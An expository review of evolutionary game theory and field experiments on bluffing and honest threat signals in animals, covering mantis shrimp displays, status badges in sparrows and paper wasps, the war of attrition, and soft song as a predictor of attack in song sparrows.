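Even a heavy penalty would not keep all threats honest, because intruders would respond to honest threats by fleeing more often, and the weakest residents could then gain by bluffing. If intruders kept to the same rule, a penalty of 20 would leave only residents stronger than 0.94 with anything to gain by threatening. An intruder of strength 0.9 would then lose if it attacked any resident that threatened, so it would do better to flee. If all intruders weaker than 0.95 fled from threats, the weakest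 resident would gain 9.5 by threatening, because it would nearly always keep its cavity, and would lose only 1 on average through the penalty, so it would again do much better by bluffing.

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons also considered a case in which every threat lowers the threatening animal's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever happens next, and found no ESS. The example again suggests why. Without the penalty, threatening is worth 5.2 to the resident of strength 0.1, 2.0 to the one of strength 0.5 and 1.2 to the one of strength 0.95. If every threat lowered the payoff by 3, only the weakest of the three would threaten, and intruders would do well to attack any resident that did. If every threat lowered it by 1, all three would threaten, and intruders could learn nothing about strength from the display. No fixed reduction can stop residents of middling strength from threatening without also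 stopping the strong ones, because strong residents gain less from being believed.

The model only partly fits the handicap principle. In their American Scientist article, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons accept that something like a handicap separates strong residents from those of middling strength, because a stronger resident is less likely to suffer if its threat fails. But they argue that earlier discussions overlooked how much more the weakest animals benefit from a threat, because they have no other way to drive a rival away.

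### How well the model fits mantis shrimp

The crucial assumption is that threatening makes the animal more vulnerable. This is plausible because a displaying resident leans out of its shelter with its clubs spread and cannot strike. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons propose testing the assumption directly by finding out whether animals that threaten and lose suffer more than those that lose without threatening.

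Sunjian's report that silent soft residents suffered more damage does not settle whether displaying adds to the harm a losing resident suffers. The residents that displayed included all those whose bluffs had succeeded, and an intruder that has fled does no damage. A test would have to compare losers that displayed with losers that did not. Even that might not reveal much extra harm, because Steger and Caldwell's soft residents fled when an intruder called their bluff. A resident that had leaned out to display would have to be hurt in the moments before it got away.

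There is also little evidence that residents of intermediate strength display less than weaker and stronger ones, as the model predicts. Steger and Caldwell compared only soft residents with hard ones. The hard-shelled residents seldom displayed, but they are a poor match for the model's middle group because they tended to attack instead, and residents in the model cannot attack first. A strong mantis shrimp may skip the display because a blow works better, not because a failed threat would put it at risk. Researchers could test the model better by recording how often residents display each day as their shells harden. If the model is right, displays should become rarer once a resident has some chance in a fight, and more common again among the strongest animals.

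The assumption that strength is hidden fits moulting better than size. Mantis shrimp can at least partly judge a rival's size, and soft residents evidently consider it when deciding whether to bluff. A fuller model would let a resident's threat depend on the intruder as well as on the resident's own strength.

*The Evolution of Bluffing in Animal Contests* (1987) modelled a bluffing resident before Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons did. A weak resident could signal that it was strong, though signalling itself reduced its fitness, and the intruder then decided whether to attack. The model had a single ESS, which depended on the value of the territory and on what residents knew that intruders did not. Residents were either weak or strong, so there was no middle group that might stay silent.

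Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, objects that in the 1995 model only the resident signals, and the intruder responds by attacking or fleeing. He argues that such a model cannot be extended to contests in which both animals signal and respond to each other's signals, as usually happens in aggressive encounters. He adds that the one-sided form suits courtship, where one animal displays and the other judges, and that it strongly favours results in which costs keep signals honest. When he let both rivals signal at once, costly signals could be stable only as signs of weakness.

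This objection has some force for mantis shrimp, because intruders also perform the meral spread. A resident that could learn something from an intruder's display might bluff only at intruders that seemed hesitant. The objection matters less for the bluff that inspired the model, because the intruders in Steger and Caldwell's trials were always hard-shelled and the main uncertainty was whether the resident could fight. It matters more for contests between two hard-shelled animals, because each is uncertain about the other.

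Noble's *Tough guys don't dance* used a computer simulation to study contests in which both sides can threaten. Two simulated animals of different strengths competed for a resource worth 100 units. Each began midway between attacking and fleeing and needed at least four steps to reach either, so its opponent could see which way it was moving. Small neural networks controlled the animals, which evolved in populations of 100 for 5,000 generations. For comparison, Noble ran versions in which the animals could not see each other's movements and versions in which they could see each other's strength directly.

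Strong animals nearly always advanced at the start. Weak ones sometimes advanced and sometimes retreated, and Noble regards their advances as attempted bluffs. But watching the opponent's movements did little to reduce all-out fights, which were about as common as among animals that could not see each other move, and far more common than among those that could see each other's strength. Noble concludes that no reliable signal of fighting ability evolved.

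The result is a reason not to assume that a stable mixture of true and false threats will evolve just because a model contains one. It is weaker evidence against the explanation for mantis shrimp, because Noble's animals had no cavity to defend and no display separate from the first steps of an attack. Advancing used a little energy whether or not the opponent attacked, which resembles the fixed penalty that produced no ESS in the 1995 model. An animal that had advanced needed longer to escape, but each blow hurt it no more than if it had never threatened.

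## Wasps and sparrows: badges that cost almost nothing

A badge of status is a marking that tends to go with high rank. In many birds it is a dark patch of feathers, and in at least one wasp it is a pattern of black spots on a yellow face. Having a badge doesn't involve the risk a mantis shrimp takes when it leans out of its shelter to threaten a rival. Badges should be most useful in large flocks whose members keep changing, where a bird often competes for food with strangers.

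The pigment takes little energy to make, so it is puzzling that weak animals do not wear the badges of strong ones. Since the 1970s, biologists have dyed and painted weak animals to give them these badges. Rivals attacked some of the altered animals and gave way to others. Later studies also cast doubt on whether two of the best-known badges correlate with rank at all in many populations.

### Dyed sparrows

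Harris's sparrows spend the winter in flocks, and the birds with more black on the crown and throat tend to dominate the paler ones. Sievert Rohwer proposed in 1975 that the birds use this difference to judge each other's fighting ability. In experiments published in 1977, he dyed subordinate birds to look like dominant ones. Their dominant flock mates attacked them, and the dyed birds did not beat them. A year later, he and Frank Rohwer reported that subordinates succeeded as cheats if they received testosterone as well as dye, apparently because a bird had to act like a dominant as well as look like one.

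Familiarity could also explain why dye alone failed. A sparrow that has already beaten a flock mate has little reason to defer to it just because its feathers have changed colour. In 1985 Rohwer reported that dyed Harris's sparrows did gain higher status than undyed controls.

Male house sparrows have a black bib on the throat and chest. In 1987 Anders Møller enlarged the bibs of some males with dye and watched them in aviaries. The dyed males got into more aggressive encounters than undyed ones, although they started a similar share of them. The dyed males' opponents had larger bibs than expected by chance, whereas the opponents of undyed males did not. The dyed males did not win a larger share of their encounters or rise higher in rank. Møller concluded that males with large bibs limit cheating by frequently challenging other large-bibbed males.

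These experiments are hard to interpret because they test two ideas at once, that rivals respond to the badge and that they control cheats. If a dyed bird rises in rank, rivals evidently respond to the badge. If it doesn't, either the badge is not a signal or rivals have some way of controlling cheats, as *Plumage colouration as a signal of social status* points out. Almost any result can therefore be made to fit the theory. To separate the two ideas, researchers need to know how strangers first respond to a badge and what happens to its wearer afterwards.

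### How attacks could keep a free badge honest

Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that a badge can be honest even if it takes nothing to produce. Hurd's *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* gives a version of his model, a game in which two animals compete for something worth *V*. Each is either strong or weak and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Both show a badge, A or B, at the same moment. Each then attacks at once, pauses before attacking, or flees. A pause gives the rival time to leave unhurt, but an immediate attack does not. In a fight, a strong animal always beats a weak one, and two equally strong animals are equally likely to win.

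Honest animals show badge A if they are strong and badge B if they are weak. They attack at once when the rival shows the same badge. A weak animal flees from a rival that shows A. A strong animal pauses when its rival shows B, and attacks only if the rival stays. Honest animals therefore fight rivals of similar strength, but a weak animal can leave a strong one without injury.

A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. Weak rivals flee, so it wins the prize from them without a fight. Strong rivals take it for an equal and attack before it can escape. Let C(0) be the harm from fighting an equal and C(1) the harm from being attacked by a stronger animal. Suppose that *V* = 10, C(0) = 4 and half the population is strong:

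| | Against a strong rival | Against a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weak animal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bluffer, if C(1) = 12 | −12 | 10 | −1 |
| Bluffer, if C(1) = 7 | −7 | 10 | 1.5 |

The honest weak animal scores 1 because it wins half its fights with other weak animals, which is worth 5, and suffers harm of 4. Honesty is better for a weak animal when *V*/2 − C(0) is greater than *V* − C(1), which means that C(1) − C(0) must exceed *V*/2, or 5 in this example. The difference is 8 in the first case, so honesty is better, and 3 in the second, so bluffing is better.

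The result also depends on how common strong animals are. If C(1) is 12 but only 40% of the population is strong, an honest weak animal averages 0.6 and a bluffer 1.2. Bluffers do better than honest weak animals when strong animals make up less than about 43% of the population. A badge could therefore be honest in one flock and open to bluffing in another, even if fights are equally harmful in both.

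No animal in this game detects a bluff. Strong animals attack every rival that shows A, and the attack harms a bluffer more than a strong animal. This would explain why Møller's dyed males had so many encounters with large-bibbed birds. The badges are also conventional signals, because the game works equally well if strong animals show B and weak ones show A. Zhang (2018), in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, presents Enquist's model as an account of signals of aggressive intent, but the animals in it differ only in strength.

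The important assumption is that a bluffer cannot escape before the first blow, and that this blow matters. Hurd defends this assumption for small prizes, such as a few seeds at a bird feeder, where one fast peck could do more harm than the seeds are worth. For larger prizes, a single peck would matter less, and a bluffer that fled quickly might do well.

### Painted sparrows that nobody punished

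White-crowned sparrows did not make the extra attacks that the game requires. In *Experiments on the Control of Deceptive Signals of Status in White-Crowned Sparrows* (1987), Fugle and Rothstein painted the black and white crown of an adult male on 20 immature females, which have brown and tan crowns and rank lowest in winter flocks. They released these birds into two wild flocks in California. For comparison, they painted another 20 in the usual immature colours and left 10 unpainted.

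The cheats won 11 of their 31 encounters with other immature birds (35%), while the controls won only 4 of 52 (8%). Both groups lost every encounter with adults. But adults attacked the cheats only 12 times, when about 13 attacks would be expected by chance. Immature birds attacked them somewhat less often than expected.

Fugle and Rothstein repeated the experiment in two aviaries that also held adults of both sexes and immature males. In the first, adult males attacked each cheat about 16 times on average and each control 23 times. In the second, all five cheats ranked above all five controls. Immature males there attacked the controls 56 times and the cheats once, even though the cheats fed near dominant birds more often than the controls did.

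The birds in the wild flocks may have treated the painted females as strangers, so familiarity would have protected the flock less than it did in Rohwer's first experiments. But that would make the lack of cheating in nature more puzzling. Fugle and Rothstein discuss whether predators might affect how bright a crown can be, but they don't explain why the badge is stable, and Laubach (2013) still describes this as unclear.

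Young females may be unable to grow the adult crown early. Natural differences in crown brightness were not related to rank among birds of the same age and sex, so the crown seems to be mainly a sign of age and sex. A bird can use the crown to avoid adult males even if crown brightness doesn't precisely indicate strength.

### If the badge did cost something

According to the handicap principle, a high production cost can also keep weak animals from wearing the badge. Hurd added a production cost to badge A in the game and showed that it can have the opposite effect.

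A strong animal gains little from its badge, because it would beat weak rivals anyway and the badge only spares it those fights. Suppose fighting a weaker rival lowers a strong animal's payoff by 0.6 and the other values are as before, with C(1) at 12. Half of its rivals are weak, so the badge raises its payoff by 0.3 per contest on average. If producing badge A lowers its payoff by 0.4, it does better to wear the free badge and fight.

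An honest sign of weakness is worth more to a weak animal, because it prevents attacks by strong rivals. Suppose the meanings are reversed, so strong animals wear the free badge and weak ones wear the badge that costs 0.4. A weak animal then averages 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If it wore the free badge instead, strong rivals would take it for an equal and it would average −1. Weak animals therefore do best to keep wearing the costly badge, and the arrangement is stable.

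Hurd notes that this would change if a third badge that cost nothing became available, because weak animals could use that one instead. The result is therefore more an argument against explaining badges by their cost than a prediction that weak animals will grow costly ornaments. Strong animals in this game will wear a badge of strength only if it costs them too little to explain why weak animals do not wear it.

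The same calculation applies to strong animals that pretend to be weak, which modellers call Trojan sparrows. When a badge takes nothing to produce, such an animal gains nothing in the game. It still has to fight strong rivals, and weak ones that would have fled now attack it. But *Trojan sparrows* uses a different model of badges and finds that this strategy can always invade an honest population, even when punishment is severe enough to stop weak animals from pretending to be strong. It concludes that badges are unstable unless something prevents animals from developing false ones.

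The disagreement probably depends on whom strong animals attack. In Hurd's game, looking weak doesn't help a strong animal avoid fights with strong rivals, because they attack any rival that stays. If strong animals left weak-looking ones alone, a Trojan sparrow could avoid the most dangerous fights and still beat weak rivals.

### Wasps with the wrong face

Paper wasps provide the best evidence that rivals respond to a mismatch between an animal's badge and its behaviour. Females of *Polistes dominulus* start nests in spring, alone or in groups. In a group, the dominant female produces most of the offspring. Their faces range from plain yellow to yellow with black spots of various shapes. Researchers score how "broken" the pattern is, giving higher scores to faces with more spots or spots with wavier edges.

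*A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp* (Tibbetts and Dale, 2004) reported that wasps with more broken facial patterns tended to be larger and to rank higher. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Tibbetts used model-aeroplane paint to make some wasps' patterns more broken and others' less. Paint that left the natural pattern intact did not aggravate fights. Discover reported that wasps with altered patterns suffered continued harassment, whether the paint made them look stronger or weaker than they were.

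Rivals might have attacked the altered wasps because their faces looked odd. To test whether the mismatch between appearance and behaviour mattered, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) changed the two separately in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*. They painted some wasps to look like the top quarter of the population and painted others without changing their patterns. They also treated some wasps for two weeks with methoprene, which mimics juvenile hormone and makes wasps behave more dominantly. In an earlier experiment, treated wasps dominated their rivals in 70% of trials.

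Each wasp then met an untreated stranger of nearly the same weight for two hours. Such contests normally end when one wasp climbs on top of the other, which crouches and lowers its antennae. Tibbetts and Izzo ran 81 trials, about 20 for each combination:

| Face | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Little aggression from the rival, and stable ranks |
| Looks stronger | Unchanged | More aggression from the rival, and more reversals of rank |
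| Unchanged | More dominant | No extra aggression, but the pair more often failed to settle their ranks |
| Looks stronger | More dominant | Little aggression from the rival, and stable ranks |

The wasps in the last row had the same kind of false face as those in the second row, but their rivals attacked them no more than they attacked controls. The paint or the unfamiliar pattern therefore cannot explain the extra aggression toward the wasps in the second row. Rivals seem to have attacked wasps that looked strong but did not act strong. This also fits the finding that Harris's sparrows succeeded as cheats only after receiving both dye and testosterone.

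This form of control differs from the one in Enquist's game, where only strong animals attack a bluffer, and they do so because they take it for strong. Here, the rivals were ordinary wasps that might have been expected to give way to a strong-looking face. The wasps that behaved dominantly but had unchanged faces had a different problem, because their rivals were slow to submit. A Trojan sparrow would have much the same problem, since weak rivals would fight it when they would have fled from a sparrow with an honest badge.

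Biologists often call the extra aggression punishment. Tibbetts and Izzo argue that a wasp can benefit from it without trying to discipline the cheat, which would explain why it spends the effort even though others share the benefit. If its rival looks strong but acts weak, the wasp can gain rank by continuing to fight, whereas it would have lost rank by trusting the rival's face. Tibbetts told Scientific American, in *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies*, that punishment "provides a benefit to the punisher". The harm to the cheat is a by-product, much as frequent fighting may harm male crayfish with weak claws even if their opponents don't suspect a bluff.

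Badges may be useful even though wasps also test each other. Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that wasps test a badge only when enough is at stake. In American experiments, wasps looking for food avoided dead wasps whose faces researchers had painted with more broken markings, and ate near those with less broken markings. Another meal is usually available, so a wasp loses little by trusting the badge. Top rank in a nest is worth a longer contest. A cheat could therefore do well in brief encounters over food but badly in fights over rank. This difference may also explain some of the conflicting results in birds.

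A false face can also affect wasps' hormones. *Socially selected ornaments influence hormone titers of signalers and receivers* (2016) reports that wasps with falsely strong faces again received more aggression than controls and had less juvenile hormone immediately after the contest. Three hours after a contest, wasps that had faced a strong-looking rival had more of the hormone than those with a weak-looking rival. Since this hormone promotes dominant behaviour, a failed bluff might leave a wasp less able to compete and its opponent more able. Researchers would have to follow the wasps into later contests to confirm this.

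### Wasps whose faces predict nothing

Because these experiments tested how wasps respond to altered faces in a laboratory, they do not show that wasps with naturally broken facial patterns do better in the wild. European studies have found little sign that they do.

Cervo, Dapporto and colleagues (2008), in *On status badges and quality signals in Polistes dominulus*, applied the same measures of facial pattern to Italian wasps. The pattern was not associated with body size, survival through the winter, rank in spring or infection with a common parasite. Larger wasps, however, were more likely to survive the winter and to become dominant.

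In the most thorough field test, Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013) followed wild nests in southern Spain for a whole season and used genetic tests to identify each offspring's mother (*Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*). Among 252 females in 38 groups, the average correlation between facial pattern and number of offspring was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The pattern did not predict rank among 97 females or survival among 118. Among wasps with spots, those with more broken facial patterns were somewhat smaller.

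Only 15% to 20% of these Spanish wasps have any facial spots, compared with about 40% in the Italian populations and about 80% in the American population that Tibbetts and Dale studied. Most Spanish contests are therefore between two wasps with plain yellow faces, so neither can judge the other by its spots. Such low variation also makes a real effect harder to detect. Green and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by studying only groups with at least one spotted female. They inferred rank indirectly, from how much time each wasp spent away from the nest.

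The badge may work in some populations and not in others. But the American evidence has weaknesses too. Green and colleagues calculate that body size accounted for less than 3% of the variation in facial pattern in the 2004 study, and a later study of a second American population found no relationship between the two. American researchers had also not yet tested whether wild wasps with more broken facial patterns leave more offspring. The painting experiments are good evidence that wasps notice a mismatch, but much weaker evidence that natural faces are a useful guide to strength.

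### The house sparrow's bib reconsidered

For decades, the house sparrow's bib was the textbook example of a badge of status. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published studies with six unpublished ones to test whether males with larger bibs rank higher. The team recalculated ranks in the same way for every study where they could get the original records of who beat whom.

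The average relationship between bib size and rank was positive but weak, with bib size accounting for about 5% of the variation. The range of plausible values for the average relationship just included zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nine small studies had found a medium-to-large effect.

The average correlation was about 0.4 in the published studies and close to zero in the unpublished ones, which included nearly as many males. The published effect also shrank over the years, and in recent studies it was no longer distinguishable from zero. One would expect this pattern if striking early results were easier to publish. Some of the teams with unpublished data had never tested the relationship, so the pattern does not mean that researchers hid failures.

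Small samples made the problem worse. Half of the estimates came from groups of six birds or fewer. If the true correlation were 0.2, a typical published test would have had only an 8.5% chance of detecting it. Most studies that small miss a weak effect, and the few that detect one are likely to overestimate it.

The analysis covers natural bibs, so it does not directly contradict Møller's finding that dyed males met more large-bibbed opponents. It does weaken his explanation, because if bib size is barely related to rank, rivals would have little reason to heed it and cheats would have little to gain. However, badges should matter most between strangers, and the birds in these studies got to know each other while researchers recorded their contests. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues had no data to test whether familiarity made a difference.

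Other species still provide some support for badges. A meta-analysis across bird species found that plumage is associated with dominance, although this effect has also declined over time and the analysis did not include unpublished data. *Morphological characteristics convey social status signals in captive tree sparrows (Passer montanus)* reports that badge size predicted success in threats and bill length predicted success in attacks, as one would expect if a badge works only until a fight begins. Among sociable weavers, African birds with a black bib, those with the smallest and largest badges survived better than those with intermediate ones. *Disruptive viability selection on a black plumage trait associated with dominance* interprets this as a sign of social costs, but the pattern varied between years.

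### Growing up with the right badge

A badge may also be honest because the same processes produce both the badge and the behaviour. Some of the genes that control dark pigment may also affect aggression, and some studies have found more testosterone in male house sparrows with larger bibs. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues point out that such a link could make bib size correlate with rank even if rivals ignored the bib. Tibbetts and Izzo report that wasps with more broken facial patterns naturally have more juvenile hormone. Methoprene, which mimics this hormone, does not change an adult wasp's face, so the link must arise earlier in life.

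This would explain why few weak animals wear the badge of strong ones, even if other animals don't punish them. A weak wasp cannot choose its facial pattern, and a mutation that gave it more spots might also make it more aggressive. But that link would have to be hard to break, because facial pattern in these wasps is partly heritable. If false badges brought an advantage, selection could favour a mutation that changed the face alone. Attacks on mismatched wasps would remove that advantage and help preserve the link.

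Conditions during development also affect the face, and some make it a better guide to quality than others. Well-fed larvae tend to develop more broken patterns. Across six populations, *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* found that wasps with parasites had less broken patterns, although Cervo and colleagues found no such relationship in Italy. Wasps that develop in cooler conditions have more variable faces, so two equally strong wasps could have different badges because one was a pupa during a colder spring.

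## Song sparrows, hermit crabs and others: do threats predict attack?

A house sparrow's bib and a wasp's face stay the same for months, so neither can show whether the animal is willing to fight today. Resolve can change much faster, for instance when a bird's mate becomes fertile. To show their resolve, animals need signals they can start and stop at will, and any animal can give such a signal. Maynard Smith argued in 1974 that animals should not reveal their intentions, and a study of bird displays five years later seemed to support him. Biologists have since tested threats by presenting wild birds with a stuffed rival that never retreats. Most of the birds' apparent threats did not reliably predict what they did next, but a very quiet song predicted attack.

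### The war of attrition

In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith modeled contests that animals settle purely by display. The display reveals little or nothing about who would win a fight, and the animal that continues longer gets the prize. Each animal decides beforehand how long it will stay, and both lose time and energy until the contest ends. Biologists call this model the war of attrition.

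If the prize is worth *V* = 10 and each minute of display lowers an animal's payoff by 1, no fixed waiting time is stable. If every animal stayed for exactly 4 minutes, each would win half its contests and average 5 − 4 = 1. An animal that stayed slightly longer would win every time and gain almost 6, so longer waits would spread. But once every animal stayed for more than 5 minutes, the average payoff would be negative, and an animal that left at once would do better.

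The stable strategy is to vary the wait unpredictably. Waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of *V*, so the chance that an animal is still displaying after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*V*). In this example, 37% of waits last longer than 10 minutes and 14% last longer than 20.

An animal with this strategy is equally likely to leave in the next moment however long it has already stayed. Over a very short time *d*, the chance that it leaves is *d*/*V*. A rival that waits for that time loses *d* by waiting and has a *d*/*V* chance of winning a prize worth *V*, so it also gains *d* on average. The gain and the loss cancel at every moment, so every waiting time does equally well against this strategy. The average contest lasts 5 minutes, so each animal loses as much by waiting, on average, as an even chance at the prize is worth.

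Animals could avoid this waste if they announced their waiting times and the one with the shorter time left immediately, but a rival could exploit a truthful announcement. If an animal announces 6 minutes, a rival that would have left after 2 can stay for just over 6 and gain nearly 4, while the announcer loses 6 and wins nothing.

Announcing 11 minutes would work better. If a rival believed the announcement, it should leave at once, because it would lose more by waiting than the prize is worth. But an animal that intends to leave after 1 minute can also announce 11, and others can announce 12 or 20. Once they do, rivals gain nothing by heeding announcements. An animal also should not let its display fade as it gets ready to leave, since a rival that noticed would wait a little longer.

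The argument depends on strict assumptions. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, contestants in the basic model cannot vary the intensity or rate of their displays, and both lose equally by waiting and value the prize equally. They therefore differ only in the waiting times they happen to choose. In real contests one animal may value the prize more, and both could benefit if the other knew this. But an animal that valued the prize less would gain by pretending to value it more, unless bluffing were risky. It is risky in Enquist's game because a rival can attack, whereas in the war of attrition a rival can only wait.

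### What birds do after a threat

Peter Caryl applied the model to birds in *Communication By Agonistic Displays* (1979). He extended it to contests in which animals can attack as well as display, assuming that attacking harms the attacker more than displaying does.

According to Hurd's summary, Caryl found that few displays, if any, led to attack more than half the time. Different displays of the same species led to attack about equally often, and after a single display a bird might be as likely to give up as to attack. Caryl concluded that very little evidence showed that birds' threats reveal how far they will go.

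Several biologists challenged this conclusion in the early 2000s, pointing out that threat displays consistently predict escalation, though weakly. A display can be informative even if attack usually does not follow it. Suppose a bird attacks in 5% of all encounters but in 40% of those in which it gives a certain display. A rival that sees the display faces eight times the usual risk of attack. Hurd accepts that the displays carry some information but agrees with Caryl that its quality is poor.

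Leimar and McNamara report that more motivated birds tend to use higher-level threats. But birds may give long sequences of different displays, and they do not always threaten early in a contest and attack late. Biologists have not agreed on why one species should have several kinds of threat.

### Threats that work are never carried out

Counting how often attacks follow displays has a more basic problem. If a threat works, the rival leaves and there is nobody to attack. An honest threat that the animal did not have to carry out then looks the same as a successful bluff. Two invented populations show how misleading the count can be:

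| | Every threat is true | Half the threats are bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | 100 |
| Rival leaves | 80 | 60 |
| Rival stays | 20 | 40 |
| Attacks | 20 | 20 |

In both populations, attack follows 20% of threats. But when the rival stays, animals in the first population always attack, while those in the second attack half the time. Some of Caryl's low figures could therefore reflect threats that made the rival leave.

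Looking only at rivals that stayed would help, but some rivals stay because they are strong, so this group may not be typical. An animal that would have attacked an average rival might back down from a strong one and be mistaken for a bluffer.

A stuffed rival avoids this problem because it stays whatever the animal does. But a false signal counts as deceptive only if the signaller benefits, and a bird gains nothing by threatening a stuffed rival and then not attacking. When a threat drives off a live rival, the bird does benefit, but nobody can tell whether it would have attacked. Bluffs about strength are easier to study because a biologist can measure a crab's claw whether or not the rival leaves.

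### The quiet song that predicts attack

Male song sparrows (*Melospiza melodia*) know roughly 5 to 15 types of song. When an intruder sings on a male's territory, the male may switch between song types more often, or he may reply with the type the intruder has just sung, which researchers call song matching. He may also wave one wing at a time or sing very softly. Normal song reaches 80 to 85 decibels, about as loud as a blender, while soft song can be as quiet as 50 decibels, about as loud as a refrigerator's hum.

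In an experiment published in 2006, Searcy, Anderson and Nowicki tested which of these behaviours predict attack. They played a male's own recorded song on his territory for one minute and recorded his response for five. They then uncovered a stuffed song sparrow, played the song for another two minutes, and gave the male 14 minutes to attack it. Twenty of the 95 males attacked. Males that sang more soft songs were more likely to attack, but song switching and song matching did not predict which males would.

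However, soft song predicted attack only in the minute before the attack. Nothing about a male's singing in the earlier five-minute period predicted attack, but how close he came to the loudspeaker did in both periods. A rival could therefore learn of the danger earlier from the male's approach than from his song.

Researchers at the University of Washington suspected that song matching had failed to predict attack because males use it earlier in a dispute. They simulated a gradual intrusion on 48 males in Seattle, playing song first from just outside the territory and then from 20 metres inside it, next to a stuffed sparrow. *Get off my lawn* (2013) describes the usual sequence as song matching, then soft song and wing waving, then attack. Thirty-one males (65%) attacked, and those that had matched the intruder's song were the most likely to do so. A few males matched the song but never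 attacked, and some others attacked without warning.

*A test of a hierarchical signalling model in song sparrows* (2013) did not find this sequence in the population it studied. Males that matched an intruder's song at the edge of their territory were no more likely than other males to sing softly when the intruder reached the centre, and they waved their wings less. Song matching may therefore be a threat in some populations but not in others.

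The evidence for soft song is more consistent. In *Sing Softly And Carry A Big Stick*, Akçay, Tom and colleagues compared males' responses to recorded song alone and to recorded song with a stuffed rival. Only soft song clearly increased when there was a rival to attack, although wing waving nearly did too. Soft song also predicts attack in swamp sparrows and black-throated blue warblers. In *Quiet violence*, 23 of 93 male Savannah sparrows (25%) attacked a simulated intruder, and the number of soft songs predicted which males would, while wing waving and aggressive calls did not. Ortolan buntings are an exception. Males sing softly during disputes, but their soft song is not an aggressive signal, according to *Soft songs in male ortolan buntings are used in an aggressive context* (Jakubowska and Osiejuk, 2018).

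No single percentage describes how often these birds carry out their threats. The share of males that attacked ranged from 21% in the 2006 experiment to 65% in Seattle, and the experiments simulated intrusions in different ways. Both figures are shares of all the males tested, including those that gave no threat, so neither measures how often a threat led to an attack.

Whether a threat predicts attack also depends on what counts as an attack. In Arnott and Elwood's hermit crabs, for example, claw display predicted more grappling but fewer shell fights. A signal can also reveal an animal's motivation more reliably than its next action. In 2008 Mark Laidre and Robert Elwood reported that hermit crabs' claw display is an honest signal of hunger, but a hungry crab might display honestly and still not attack if its opponent turned out to be too strong.

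### Do rivals retaliate against soft song?

Soft song takes little energy, so something else must deter males from using it when they are unwilling to fight. The deterrent may be that soft song provokes the listener to attack. A male that is about to attack loses little if his rival attacks first, but a bluffer gets a fight he was trying to avoid.

In *Soft song in song sparrows*, Anderson, Nowicki and Searcy (2007) reported the first test of whether retaliation keeps soft song honest. They used recordings of two kinds of soft song. "Crystallized" soft song is a quiet version of a male's normal song, and "warbled" soft song has a looser structure that males never use at full volume. Males responded equally aggressively to normal and crystallized soft song, and equally aggressively to crystallized and warbled soft song. They concluded that retaliation does not keep soft song honest.

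Templeton, Akçay and colleagues (2012), in *Soft song is a reliable signal of aggressive intent in song sparrows*, thought the design of the earlier experiment might have hidden the effect. An intruder singing in the middle of a territory is such a serious threat that males may respond almost as strongly as they can to any song. The experiment also gave males no stuffed bird to attack and did not directly compare normal song with warbled soft song.

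Templeton and colleagues therefore tested 18 males in Seattle with a stuffed bird. They lured each male to within 4 metres with loud song, then kept playing it for another minute. For the next ten minutes they played either more loud song, at 80 decibels, or a mixture of crystallized and warbled soft song, at 60 decibels. Each male heard the other kind of song on another day. The trial ended early if the male attacked.

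| Response | To loud song | To soft song |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time within half a metre of the stuffed bird | 35% | 54% |
| Wing waves per minute | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| Share of the male's own songs that were soft | 63% | 79% |
| Trials that ended in attack | 4 of 18 (22%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in attacks was not. Ten males never attacked and four attacked in both trials, so only the other four could show an effect. All four attacked the stuffed bird in the trial with soft song but not in the trial with loud song. If the kind of song made no difference, all four would attack in the same kind of trial 12.5% of the time.

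In the same year, Anderson, Searcy and colleagues (2012) compared males' responses to warbled soft song and normal song in *The receiver-dependent cost of soft song*. They first measured each male's aggressiveness to find out whether only the most aggressive males would retaliate. Nearly all the males responded more strongly to warbled soft song than to normal song. Together, the two 2012 experiments are good evidence that soft song provokes listeners, and they suggest that the warbled form is responsible.

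These experiments do not show that retaliation deters bluffers. To do so, retaliation would have to harm males unwilling to fight more than willing ones, and the experiments measured only how listeners behaved toward a loudspeaker or a stuffed bird. They also tested how territory owners respond to an intruder's soft song, whereas the evidence that soft song predicts attack comes from owners singing at an intruder. An intruder might respond to an owner's soft song by leaving.

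Retaliation also does not explain why the threat is quiet. If soft song is a conventional signal, loud song could serve just as well. In some other species, louder song provokes more aggression, as expected if the link between volume and threat is partly conventional.

### Threatening within reach

A threat may also be honest because it leaves the animal open to attack, as in the mantis shrimp model. Szabolcs Számadó has argued that being close to a rival can be enough to create this danger, which he calls proximity risk. An animal that threatens from far away can escape if its rival attacks, but one that threatens from within reach may not. Suppose a prize is worth 10, an injury is worth −40, and 30% of rivals attack when threatened while the rest give up the prize. An animal unwilling to fight would get nothing if it left. If it bluffs from a distance at which an attacker would catch and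 injure it 10% of the time, it gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 on average. If it bluffs from so close that an attacker would injure it 90% of the time, it loses 3.8 on average. An animal willing to fight has less to lose by coming close, because it would have to come close to attack anyway.

On this account, rivals should ignore distant threats more often than close ones. In song sparrows, a male's distance from the loudspeaker predicted whether he would attack, which fits the account in one respect. But a male has to approach a rival before he can attack it, so distance would predict attack even if approaching carried no risk.

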